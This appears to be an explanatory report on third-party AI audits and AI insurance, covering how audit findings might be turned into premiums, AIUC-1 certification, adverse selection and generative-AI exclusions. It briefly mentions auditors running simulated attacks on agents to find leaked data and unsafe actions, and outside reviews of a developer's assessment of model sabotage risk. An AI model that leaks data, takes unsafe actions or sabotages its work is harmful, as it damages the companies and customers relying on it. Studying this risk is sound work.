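# Third-party AI audits and the lack of a common price for model risk

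## What audits, insurance and a price for model risk are

In a third-party AI audit, a body independent of the maker examines an AI system, or the company that makes it, against stated claims or standards. Audits are a form of AI assurance, a group of services that measure and report how trustworthy an AI system is and that also include testing and certification. Under an AI insurance contract, an insurer pays for losses that an AI system causes. Auditors and insurers both deal with model risk, which is the chance and size of losses from an AI system's errors, misuse or failure. Auditors describe this risk in findings and insurers have to price it, but how to turn a finding into a price is far from settled.

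### From a wrong answer to a premium

An airline whose AI agent answers customers' questions about refunds might want insurance against the agent's mistakes. Air Canada has already had to pay for a mistake of this kind. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a passenger had booked flights after a death in the family. According to the chatbot on the airline's website, customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but Air Canada's policy allowed no applications after travel. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The case helps show who pays for such a mistake and how much, but not how often a modern agent gets an answer wrong, because Air Canada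 gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was.

The airline in the example probably did not build its agent from scratch. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI develop foundation models, general-purpose AI models that many other companies build products on. A downstream developer turns such a model into an agent. Intercom, for example, sells a customer-service agent named Fin. The airline is the deployer, the company that puts the agent into use, and in the Air Canada case the deployer paid.

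Before approaching an insurer, the airline can seek a certificate for its agent. One standard written for AI agents is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* includes answers that misstate refund policies, prices or eligibility among the failures a certified agent should have controls against. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* describes the process for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate and sells agents to others. The process begins with a review of gaps in the agent's safeguards and policies, which the company then fixes. Next, AIUC runs simulated attacks against the live system, looking for invented answers, leaked data and unsafe actions. Finally, an auditor independently weighs the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman, which also certifies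 companies under the AI management standard ISO 42001, was the first auditor AIUC authorised. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, took its voice agent through the process in four weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, with fresh technical tests every quarter.

A company that passes the audit receives a report, a certificate, a badge for its sales material and pass/fail rates for each category of risk. Limebear mentions no estimate of what the agent will cost in claims. Insurers have still written cover on this basis. ElevenLabs (2026) announced in February that it had obtained a policy for its voice agents after 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. It calls the output of such tests the "empirical risk profiles" that insurers require. The announcement does not explain how the insurer derived a premium from those profiles.

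A small calculation shows what the conversion involves. Its figures are invented, except for the C$812 cost of a refund claim, which comes from the Air Canada case.

1. A tester puts 1,000 typical refund questions to the agent, which answers five of them wrongly. The failure probability is 0.5 percent per question.
2. The airline expects 200,000 refund questions a year, and so about 1,000 wrong answers.
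3. One wrong answer in 20 ends in a claim. That makes 50 claims a year, at a total cost of C$40,600.
4. Each year there is also a one-in-fifty chance of something much worse, say a lawsuit on behalf of thousands of customers that costs C$2 million. Averaged over many years, this adds C$40,000 a year.
5. The expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its average size, over a stated period and amount of use. Here it comes to C$80,600 a year.
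6. The insurer adds charges for uncertainty, capital, costs and profit, and asks for a premium of C$130,000.

The tester supplied only the first of these numbers, and the airline knows how many questions it receives. Nobody in the chain has observed the share of wrong answers that lead to claims or the chance of the big lawsuit, and the result depends heavily on both. If one wrong answer in 200 led to a claim, instead of one in 20, the refund claims would cost C$4,060 a year. The result also depends on the contract. If the airline had to pay the first C$1,000 of every claim itself, as a deductible, the insurer would pay nothing for refunds and its expected loss would fall by half.

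The charges in the last step are there because losses are below average in most years and far above it in a rare bad one. An insurer's loss ratio is the claims it pays divided by the premiums it earns. For this policy the ratio is 62 percent over the long run, but 31 percent in 49 years out of 50. In the remaining year the insurer pays out almost 16 times the premium. It needs capital to survive that year, and capital costs money. The simulation in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) builds its premiums from similar parts: pure expected loss, a load for losses under stress and a load for expenses.

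The insurer can pass some of the exposure to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Because a reinsurer covers many insurers, it has particular reason to worry about accumulation risk, the risk that one cause, such as a fault in a widely used foundation model, produces claims from many policyholders at once. Regulators influence the chain from outside. In the United States, for example, insurance regulators approve the forms insurers use to exclude AI from their policies.

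Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that handing a task to an agent is acceptable when the expected benefit exceeds the combined premium, cost of controls and remaining risk. If the agent saves the airline C$500,000 a year, while the premium costs C$130,000, staff who check its answers cost C$60,000 and uninsured harm averages C$50,000, the airline should use the agent by this test. It must decide separately whether to insure. It would be paying C$130,000 to avoid an average loss of C$80,600, which makes sense only if a C$2 million loss in a single year would do it serious damage. A large airline might reasonably keep the risk, but a loss that size might put a small travel agency with the same agent out of business.

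The airline may already have some coverage. A general liability policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI provides silent coverage, which means the insurer may have to pay for the agent's mistakes even though it never charged for that risk. An insurer that notices this can add an exclusion, a clause that removes a named kind of loss from the policy. Affirmative coverage names AI losses and includes a price for them. Only affirmative coverage requires anyone to work through the six steps.

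### What the insurer cannot see

Underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price. It goes wrong when the applicant knows much more than the insurer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two voice agents that handle financial advice and look alike from outside, although only one has robust output filters and human oversight.

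Suppose a competitor of the airline runs the same refund agent with few safeguards, and its expected loss is three times as high, at C$241,800. An insurer that cannot tell the two airlines apart has to start from the average, C$161,200, which is twice what the careful airline costs to insure. The careful airline declines the offer, and the insurer is left with the careless one at a premium below its expected loss. This is adverse selection, in which riskier buyers are more likely to take up cover because the insurer cannot distinguish them from safer ones. An audit could prevent it, provided the insurer knows how much to reduce the premium for a good result.

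Xu and colleagues simulated a market in which every customer pays the same price for the same AI product. Customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 for each monitored task, while financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. The researchers' own rules generated the losses, so these amounts are weak evidence about a real market. One would still expect a single price to favor customers with more at stake, because a wrong action by the same model can be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another.

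Moral hazard, which arises after the sale, is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. With full cover, the airline has less reason to spend C$60,000 a year on staff who check the agent's answers, and the error rate the tester measured may no longer hold. The C$1,000 deductible would help, because the airline would again pay every refund claim itself. Quarterly retests would help too, if the insurer sees the results and can act on them.

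### Audits, evaluations and certificates

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four terms that people in the field often use loosely. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Certification is the formal decision that a system has met a standard.

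The airline's agent went through all of these. Counting the five wrong answers was an evaluation. If the airline claims that the agent hands disputed refunds to human staff, checking that claim is verification. The auditor's examination of the whole file is the audit, and the certificate records its outcome.

Brundage and colleagues write mainly about developers of the most advanced models, and argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. According to Trout and colleagues, AIUC-1 contains no controls for the upstream model providers. An airline could therefore hold a valid certificate for an agent built on a model that no independent auditor has examined.

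Banks have audited and validated models for much longer, but they define model risk more narrowly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines it as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, for example from decisions that rely on a model's output. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates. The guidance therefore covers a statistical model of loan defaults, but it excludes generative and agentic AI, such as the refund agent, as "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another US bank supervisor, issued the same text. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the guidance is not enforceable and that the supervisors plan to ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic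 AI. Fifteen years of supervisory practice in banking have therefore produced no ready-made method for pricing an agent's mistakes.

### Four things that go by the name of risk metric

Much confusion about pricing comes from using the term "risk metric" for quantities that contain very different amounts of information. The table applies four of these quantities to the refund agent.

| Kind of metric | Example | What an insurer still needs |
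|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The agent holds a certificate | How often the agent fails, and what failures cost |
| Ordinal grade | The agent gets a B on a scale from A to D | How much worse a B is than an A, in money |
| Probability of a defined event | The agent gets 0.5 percent of refund answers wrong | Number of questions, share that become claims, cost per claim |
| Expected loss in money | C$80,600 a year | Charges for uncertainty, capital, costs and profit |

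Outsiders mostly see the information in the top row. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Ada*, a public registry entry for another customer-service agent, names AIUC-1 and describes what the standard verifies. The pass/fail rates in an audit report come closer to the third row, though they measure failures under simulated attack rather than among ordinary customers.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels meaning that outsiders can have more confidence in the auditor's conclusions. Such grades are easy to misread as measurements of how safe the system is. A very thorough audit might conclude with great confidence that a system is dangerous.

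An insurer can't set a premium from a grade alone, even if the grade does describe safety. Suppose two agents both earn a B, and both get 0.5 percent of their tasks wrong. One answers refund questions, where a costly mistake comes to C$812. The other places trades for a brokerage, where a costly mistake comes to C$20,000. An insurer that charged the same for both would ignore a roughly 25-fold difference in the cost of each such mistake. The insurer also can't tell from the grades whether to charge a tenth more or ten times more for an agent with a C than for one with a B. To price a B, someone has to find out how much the mistakes of B-rated agents cost in each line of work.

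Insurers already have a common risk measure for fire. Trout and colleagues describe a US schedule that scores communities from 0 to 105.5 points on their ability to put out fires, based on factors such as equipment, training and water supply. Property insurers charge less where the score is better. The schedule descends from a 1915 version, so insurers have had a century to compare scores with fires. Trout and colleagues would like a similar composite score for AI agents. It would be a common risk measure if many auditors, insurers and regulators defined and used it in the same way. But AI agents have no comparable loss history, and they change far faster than firefighting services.

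### The claim and its rivals

Few companies buy AI audits, and insurers offer little affirmative coverage. One explanation is that auditors, insurers and buyers share no method for turning an audit finding into an expected loss and a price. Without such a method, an insurer cannot tell how much a good audit should lower the premium. Companies then have less reason to pay for audits, so insurers learn little about which findings go with which losses.

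Brundage and colleagues come close to this view. They write that insurance markets "cannot function without reliable information", and that third-party audits would give insurers verified, standardised data for telling companies apart. But without a method of pricing, an insurer could have many verified audit reports and still not know what a failed test costs. Trout and colleagues emphasise pricing more, and regard the rest of the insurance system as futile if insurers cannot price the risk profitably. People from AIUC co-wrote both papers, and the company stands to gain if insurers accept audit results as a basis for cover, which is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere.

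The ElevenLabs policy counts against the strongest version of the claim, since an insurer evidently can set terms without a common method. The policy doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which both markets stay thin because each insurer's price is a private judgement that competitors, reinsurers and buyers have no good way to check. The rival explanations are that weak liability leaves companies with little to insure against, that most companies have no legal duty to undergo an audit, that auditors get too little access to the systems they examine, and that buyers have reason to doubt the auditors' quality.

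## How small the audit and insurance markets for AI are

The markets for AI audits and AI insurance can be thin by some measures but not others. A market can have few buyers or little revenue. Insurance policies can have limits (the most an insurer will pay) far below the losses that buyers fear. Audit results can differ too much in form to be compared across sellers. The number of buyers is the hardest of these to check because public data cover sellers and products much better than buyers.

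### Many assurance firms, few independent auditors

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has the most detailed count of sellers. It estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing about 12,600 people and generating £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus what they buy in from others). AI assurance is already a fair-sized industry compared with the UK's much older cyber security assurance business, which DSIT estimates at nearly £4 billion.

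Most of the UK AI assurance market is not auditing. Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in AI assurance. The others are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that mainly adopt AI in-house. The specialists, most of them small, contributed £0.36 billion, or about £4.3 million each. The total also includes developers that sell testing tools and consultancies that train clients' staff, though neither activity involves independently examining anyone's system. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes third-party firms as a relatively small portion of the market but gives no figure for them. It also says the 2024 study found 161 "UK-based assurance firms", but does not reconcile that number with the 524. The value of third-party audits in Britain is therefore unknown, but probably well below £1 billion.

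The government has published two forecasts of the market's size in 2035, and one is almost three times the other. DSIT's £6.53 billion is roughly what the market would reach if it kept growing as it did over the previous five years, even with many of its current barriers in place, though the minister's foreword to the same study makes the figure conditional on government action. The later roadmap forecasts over £18.8 billion, provided that barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed. The market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024, so it would have to grow about 18 percent a year to reach the lower forecast and about 30 percent a year to reach the higher one. The gap seems to come from how much AI the government expects companies to use, since more AI means more to assure, and there was no new count of auditors behind it. Neither forecast separates audits from training, advice and software.

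Buyers have little help in telling a good auditor from a bad one. According to the roadmap, people who assess AI can earn certificates of competence, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues them. Technical standards are still developing, and assurance firms often tailor their services to the client, so two auditors could examine similar refund agents without using any of the same tests.

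### Outside testing of the most capable models

Independent scrutiny is scarcer still for frontier models, the most capable foundation models. In a survey of this work as of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues concluded that frontier AI auditing as they define it, with deep and secure access to non-public information, did not yet exist. The existing field of evaluators had perhaps a few hundred full-time staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests what models can do, had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which looks mainly for deceptive behaviour, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

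| Dimension | Situation at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers published sparse accounts, sometimes without naming the evaluator |
| Access | Most evaluators could only send a model inputs and read its outputs |
| Rigour | Evaluators had days or weeks, and far less computing power than developers |
| Standardisation | Each evaluator negotiated confidential terms with each developer |
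| Monitoring | Evaluators took one-off snapshots of systems that developers kept changing |
| Scope | Most tests concerned the model, and few concerned the company |
| Scale | A handful of developers took part, all voluntarily |
| Independence | Evaluators depended on developers for access and sometimes for money |
| Maturity | A few specialised nonprofits and government institutes did most of the work |

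Evaluators reported that providers updated models during a test, or switched to weaker versions without notice when their servers were overloaded. Evaluators also used different threat models and scoring rules, which can make comparisons between assessments meaningless, according to Brundage and colleagues. An insurer could not have used such results to rank two foundation models by risk.

Coverage was also uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators. Google DeepMind used outside testers but did not usually name them, and Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of Chinese models before release.

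The survey relies partly on the researchers' own experience, because much of this work is confidential. Several of them work for evaluators or for AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier auditing, which puts them in a good position to know about the gaps but also gives them an interest in filling them. METR had reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would commit sabotage, and had seen an unredacted version of a safety document. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this progress, counting the review among the first to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels. In December 2025, eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. For 2026, the UK government planned an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications in the spring. The fund is small compared with the £66 million a year for the government's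 own institute.

### Silent coverage and the spread of exclusions

Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage as of March 2026. The estimate can only be rough, since the same report quotes a complaint that portfolio managers have no data on their exposure to AI. A large majority is still plausible, because affirmative policies are few and new, while cyber, professional and general liability policies are widespread.

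Silent coverage is uncertain protection. Cyber insurance may pay after a criminal uses AI to break into a company, but according to the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, it generally does not cover liability for what the company's own AI produces, such as defamation or invented answers. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that silent wording could lead to disputed claims in several types of policy, and that the market had no clear standard.

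Insurers are now resolving some of this ambiguity by excluding generative AI from coverage. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy language for US insurers, published generative AI exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. The broadest form, CG 40 47, excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage connected with products or completed work.

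The words "arising out of" make the broadest form apply widely. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a contractor who uses AI for only one cost estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer may be able to refuse the whole claim.

These forms would matter less to the airline with the refund agent, because a wrong answer about a refund causes a purely financial loss, which general liability policies usually don't cover. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers professional mistakes, is a more natural fit. But the airline's E&O policy might contain a broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes it as excluding "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence",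 by anyone.

The exclusions spread quickly. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace whose data Rosanes reports, found no generative AI exclusions in state filings in mid-2025. By July 31, 2026 it counted 4,078 state-level records, of which 2,369 were in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* relays a report that state regulators approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to add exclusions, including requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers.

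It is harder to know how many businesses have lost coverage, because a count of filings does not show how many policies contain the exclusions. A filing only lets an insurer use an exclusion, and ISO's forms are optional. In July, Insurance Journal (2026) quoted an industry observer who thought the rise in filings was likely a prelude to adoption. The forms could affect many businesses, since PYMNTS cites an estimate that ISO forms underpin about 82 percent of US property and casualty policies. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as still spreading through general liability and E&O policies.

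The filings may also understate how much insurers are cutting AI coverage. The Trades Coverage data leave out most of the market for unusual risks, where insurers don't need state approval for their policy forms. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may be reducing coverage by revising definitions and base forms, without adding a conspicuous AI exclusion.

PYMNTS interprets the exclusions as a sign that insurers don't know what AI losses will cost. That would fit the claim that the missing piece is a pricing method. But an insurer might also exclude AI because it fears one very large loss across many customers, or because it hopes to sell the coverage back at a separate price. Munich Re's head of AI insurance, whom Trout and colleagues cite, expects the exclusions to create such "repurchase demand". Some buyers still have few options, though. Trades Coverage found no standalone AI policy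 for contractors from an admitted insurer, meaning one that a state has licensed. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability.

### What insurers now sell

Affirmative coverage exists, but most of it is very new. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 affirmative products and endorsements (additions to an existing policy) as of May 2026. The table shows seven of them.

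| Product | Start | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | Backs a seller's guarantee of its model's performance |
| Axa XL endorsement | October 2024 | Adds generative AI risks to cyber insurance |
| Armilla AI Liability | April 2025 | Model errors and agent failures, up to $25 million since January 2026 |
| AIUC AI Liability | July 2025 | Agent failures, up to $50 million, tied to an AIUC-1 audit |
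| Coalition Deepfake Response | December 2025 | Costs of responding to a deepfake |
| Testudo AI Liability | January 2026 | AI liability for mid-sized companies |
| HSB AI Liability | March 2026 | AI liability for small businesses |

Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing general agents, which design and sell policies while other insurers carry most or all of the risk, so their capacity depends on those insurers. According to *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026), Chaucer, Axis Capital, Swiss Re and Greenlight Re back Armilla's products.

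PYMNTS reports that standalone AI policies have limits from $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. A $50 million policy would cover the airline's worst case in the earlier example, a C$2 million lawsuit, many times over. But Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest corporate deployments will need limits 10 to 100 times higher than today's, which would mean $500 million to $5 billion. They also describe current products as expensive, in short supply and often narrow. Low limits are therefore a problem mainly for big companies, and a small firm is more likely to struggle to find a suitable policy at all.

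The amount of money involved appears tiny. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an opinion article from Insurance Thought Leadership, calls total dedicated premium "immaterial". Testudo's chief executive, who has an incentive to promote the market, calls generative AI coverage a "fairly unique niche", according to S&P Global. Firmer numbers would have to come from insurers. Trout and colleagues want them to report their affirmative policies, premiums and loss ratios separately, as US insurers already do for cyber.

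Prices are also hard to compare because insurance contracts that cover the same mistake may pay different people after different events. For invented answers, a company can buy liability insurance from Armilla, which pays when someone makes a claim against the company. Munich Re's aiSure instead backs an AI vendor's promise to its customers about performance.

### A map of 55 threats and 26 products

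Leung and colleagues built a matrix of 55 threats and 26 insurance items to see which AI losses insurers claim to cover. They took most of the threats from the catalogues of OWASP and MITRE, two organisations that classify security risks. The threats include invented answers, deepfake fraud and malicious instructions hidden in documents. The insurance items are the 14 affirmative products, six older types of policy, such as cyber and errors and omissions (E&O), and six exclusions or groups of exclusions.

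Each of the 1,430 cells has one of four codes: affirmative, silent, excluded or no public position. A cell is affirmative if the insurer's product page names the threat or uses general wording, such as "AI Model Error", that plausibly includes it. A cell is excluded if an exclusion form's wording includes the threat. A single trade-press report can justify a silent code at most. Three people coded every cell independently, using language models to help find sources, and then discussed their disagreements. If they still disagreed, they chose the more cautious code.

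Insurers had no visible public position in 969 cells. The other 461 were 243 affirmative, 127 silent and 91 excluded, so insurers claimed to cover the threat in 53 percent of those 461. Insurers claim that eight products cover invented answers, the threat closest to the airline's refund problem. They don't claim that any product covers "shadow AI", in which employees use AI tools without their employer's approval.

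The 53 percent is based on what insurers say publicly, not on the contracts customers sign, so it does not measure the share of AI risk that companies can insure. The researchers treat their count as an upper bound and expect that a stricter coding based on contract wording would produce substantially fewer affirmative cells. An insurer may advertise cover for "hallucination" but limit it in the contract to certain customers, causes or amounts.

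The choice of products also raises the affirmative share, since more than half of the 26 items were included because someone offers them as AI coverage. The cells aren't weighted by sales either. AIUC's policy accounts for 44 affirmative cells, while ISO's exclusions, which any US insurer using ISO forms can adopt, account for only three excluded cells because the researchers read the public wording narrowly. A count weighted by policies in force would almost certainly look much less favourable to buyers. The matrix is better evidence that insurers disagree, since some sell cover for losses that others exclude.

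It contains no information on claims. Armilla and AIUC have sold this coverage for less than two policy years, and Munich Re does not publish losses for aiSure. A companion study described by Leung and colleagues matched the same 55 threats to 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Insurers say that seven products cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world comes to differ from a model's training data, but the incident records contained no case of it. They say that only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may be more common than the records suggest, since a slow decline in accuracy rarely makes the news. Still, the mismatch suggests that insurers aren't choosing what to cover based on public incidents.

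A further study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits points to a similar lack of loss experience. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reported in October that companies that only deploy AI barely appear in the data, though they are the natural customers for most of the new policies.

### Growth from a small base

Both markets are growing. DSIT counted 84 specialised assurance firms, up from 17 in a 2023 government study, though a change in how researchers searched for firms could account for part of the increase. Most of the products with dates in Leung and colleagues' catalogue have appeared since 2024. *Does AI need its own insurance market?* (Snape, October 2026) reported that dedicated AI policies were becoming more common, although much of the exposure still fell under older types of insurance.

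AI use is also growing quickly, so more coverage may not mean that a larger share of the risk is insured. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that corporate spending on frontier AI grew by over 300 percent in 2025. Rosanes reports that 38 percent of building contractors, who are now losing silent coverage, said in a 2026 survey that AI was having a measurable effect on their business, up from 17 percent a year earlier.

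Many businesses say they want insurance against AI-related risks, but the small amount of premium suggests that few of them have bought it yet. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, more than 90 percent of businesses believed they needed such protection. Over two thirds said they were willing to pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it, as Trout and colleagues report, though their answers did not commit them to buying a policy.

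## Why an audit without a price attached finds few buyers

Businesses that say they want AI insurance may not buy it because the price is too high for the risk they think they carry. Economists have long recognized that an insurer that can't tell careful companies from careless ones might be unable to offer the careful ones a better price. An audit could help by showing the insurer which companies are careful, but the same reasoning suggests that it is worth much less to its buyer if nobody can put a monetary value on the result.

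### How bad risks drive out good ones

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. Suppose owners' valuations of their cars are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. Every car should sell. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so every car must sell at the same price. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, owners who value their cars at more than $750 withdraw, and the average falls again. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

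The owner of a good car leaves the market because buyers offer only what an average car is worth. For the same reason, a seller who improves quality gets little of the benefit, since the improvement raises the group's average and most of the gain goes to the group. The careful airline that turned down an average-priced policy was in the same position.

Akerlof applied the argument to medical insurance for Americans over 65. He asked why its price didn't rise to match the risk, and he answered that each increase drove away the healthiest customers, because customers knew more about their own health than the insurer did. In a 1956 survey, 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31 percent of those over 65 did.

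Suppose five companies run AI agents with expected losses of $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $400,000 and $500,000 a year. Each company knows its own figure and would pay up to a fifth more than that for cover. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge at least the average, $300,000, even if it has no other costs. The two safest companies would pay at most $120,000 and $240,000, so they decline. The other three have an average expected loss of $400,000, and when the insurer raises its price to that level, the $300,000 company leaves too. The price settles at $450,000 with only two companies insured, although all five would have paid more than their own expected losses.

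This assumes that companies know their own risk, but many that use AI probably don't. Akerlof notes that trade can go ahead if both sides have the same estimates of quality. If an insurer and an airline know equally little about how often an agent errs, they are roughly in that position, and the insurer faces uncertainty rather than adverse selection. An audit could even create adverse selection, because an airline that commissions one privately and gets a bad result knows something its insurer does not.

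### What a certificate adds

If an audit measured each company's expected loss, the insurer could price each policy separately and all five companies would buy. A pass/fail certificate helps much less. Suppose an auditor passes companies whose expected loss is below $250,000. The insurer first charges the two that pass $150,000, their average. The safest company would pay only $120,000 and declines, so the price for the other rises to $200,000. One of the three that fail also drops out, and the price for the remaining two rises to $450,000, as before. Three of the five companies end up insured, one more than without the certificate, but the safest company still gains nothing from passing.

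An auditor may still have good reason to sell such a blunt result. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 vendors sell agents whose values to customers are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and customers assume that an agent without a certificate is worthless.

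- If the certifier publishes each agent's exact value, a vendor buys a certificate only when its agent is worth more than the fee. The most profitable fee is $50,000. Half the vendors pay it, and the certifier earns $2.5 million.
- If every agent receives the same certificate, customers pay $50,000, the average value, for any certified agent. All 100 vendors are then willing to pay a fee just under $50,000, and the certifier earns almost $5 million.

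The certifier earns twice as much from the uniform certificate, which doesn't show customers which agent is better. Lizzeri also showed that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they know.

AI certifiers are in a weaker position than this monopolist. Most agents have no certificate, so customers have little reason to assume the worst about an agent that lacks one, and a company that dislikes AIUC-1 can seek ISO 42001 certification instead. But competition may not produce detailed results. According to *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019), simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. Most AI audits are voluntary, so AI companies usually have that choice.

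Consumer products show the same pattern. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on certification, reports that certifiers that award pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep exact test results confidential. It also compares two US energy labels: the voluntary Energy Star label, which indicates only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, and the EnergyGuide label, which is mandatory for large appliances and gives the expected energy cost. An AI insurer would want something like the EnergyGuide label, which converts a test result into dollars, but manufacturers provide that label because the government requires it.

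A company can show its insurer the full audit report in private. If the insurer can work out what the report implies about claims, it can still offer a good price even when the public certificate gives little detail.

### When an audit pays for itself

Suppose, for illustration, that an audit costs $100,000 a year and earns a 25 percent discount on the company's insurance premium. The insurance savings alone cover the audit only if the premium is at least $400,000. Judging by the premiums reported for standalone AI policies, only the largest policies would reach that threshold.

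The break-even premium falls from $1 million at a 10 percent discount to $200,000 at 50 percent. If the company thinks there is an even chance that its insurer will ignore the audit, the break-even premium at a 25 percent discount doubles to $800,000. A shared pricing method would help because the company could find out what a good result was worth before paying for the audit.

The airline from the earlier example shows how large a justified discount could be. An insurer that couldn't tell it from its careless competitor would start from the average of the two and, with charges in the same proportion as before, ask for C$260,000. If an audit convinced the insurer that this airline was the careful one, the premium would fall to C$130,000, saving the airline more than the C$100,000 cost of the audit. If the insurer gave a customary 5 percent discount for any certificate, the airline would save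 only C$13,000 and probably wouldn't buy the audit.

Insurance is only one possible reward. The table adds others, again with invented numbers, for a company that can get the 25 percent discount.

| Rewards besides the discount | Value per year | Break-even premium |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $400,000 |
| An extra $200,000 sales contract at a 30 percent profit margin | $60,000 | $160,000 |
| The sales contract, and a fifth off $50,000 of expected uninsured losses | $70,000 | $120,000 |
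| Both of these, and a one-in-four chance of a $2 million government contract at a 10 percent margin | $120,000 | No insurance needed |

A company in the last row would buy the audit even if its insurer ignored the report. This is a serious problem for the claim that audits sell badly because they have no price attached, since a customer can create demand by insisting on a certificate, without anyone estimating a loss.

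Liability can also make an audit less attractive, because a lawyer suing the company could use the report as evidence that it knew about a fault. If that risk costs the company an average of $40,000 a year, the break-even premium in the first row rises from $400,000 to $560,000.

### What else makes companies buy audits

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, concludes in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* (March 2026) that regulation, liability or market expectations drive demand for independent assurance. It expects insurance to increase that demand eventually but calls it "not a ready-made lever", because insurance needs many of the same things that assurance lacks. It also expects insurance to deal mainly with legal liability, so premiums would not reflect some kinds of AI risk.

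Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* lists reasons for weak demand. Regulators haven't made clear what they expect, and companies know little about what outside assurers offer or about the risks of new systems. Companies also worry about exposing proprietary technology. The lack of a method for pricing audit results isn't on the list. At a workshop in Glasgow, Pratt and colleagues asked 76 people which measures looked most promising for raising demand. Legislation came first with 46 percent, followed by greater transparency, such as incident reporting, with 41 percent. Fewer people chose promoting insurance or giving legal protection to companies whose systems have undergone assurance.

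The poll is weak evidence, since attendees at an AI standards summit are probably more inclined than most people to favour legislation. Pratt also suggests that they may have understood the insurance option less well. The report draws on consultations during 2025. The working group that guided it, as listed in Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, includes assurance firms and AI companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, but no insurer. A group with several underwriters might have said more about pricing.

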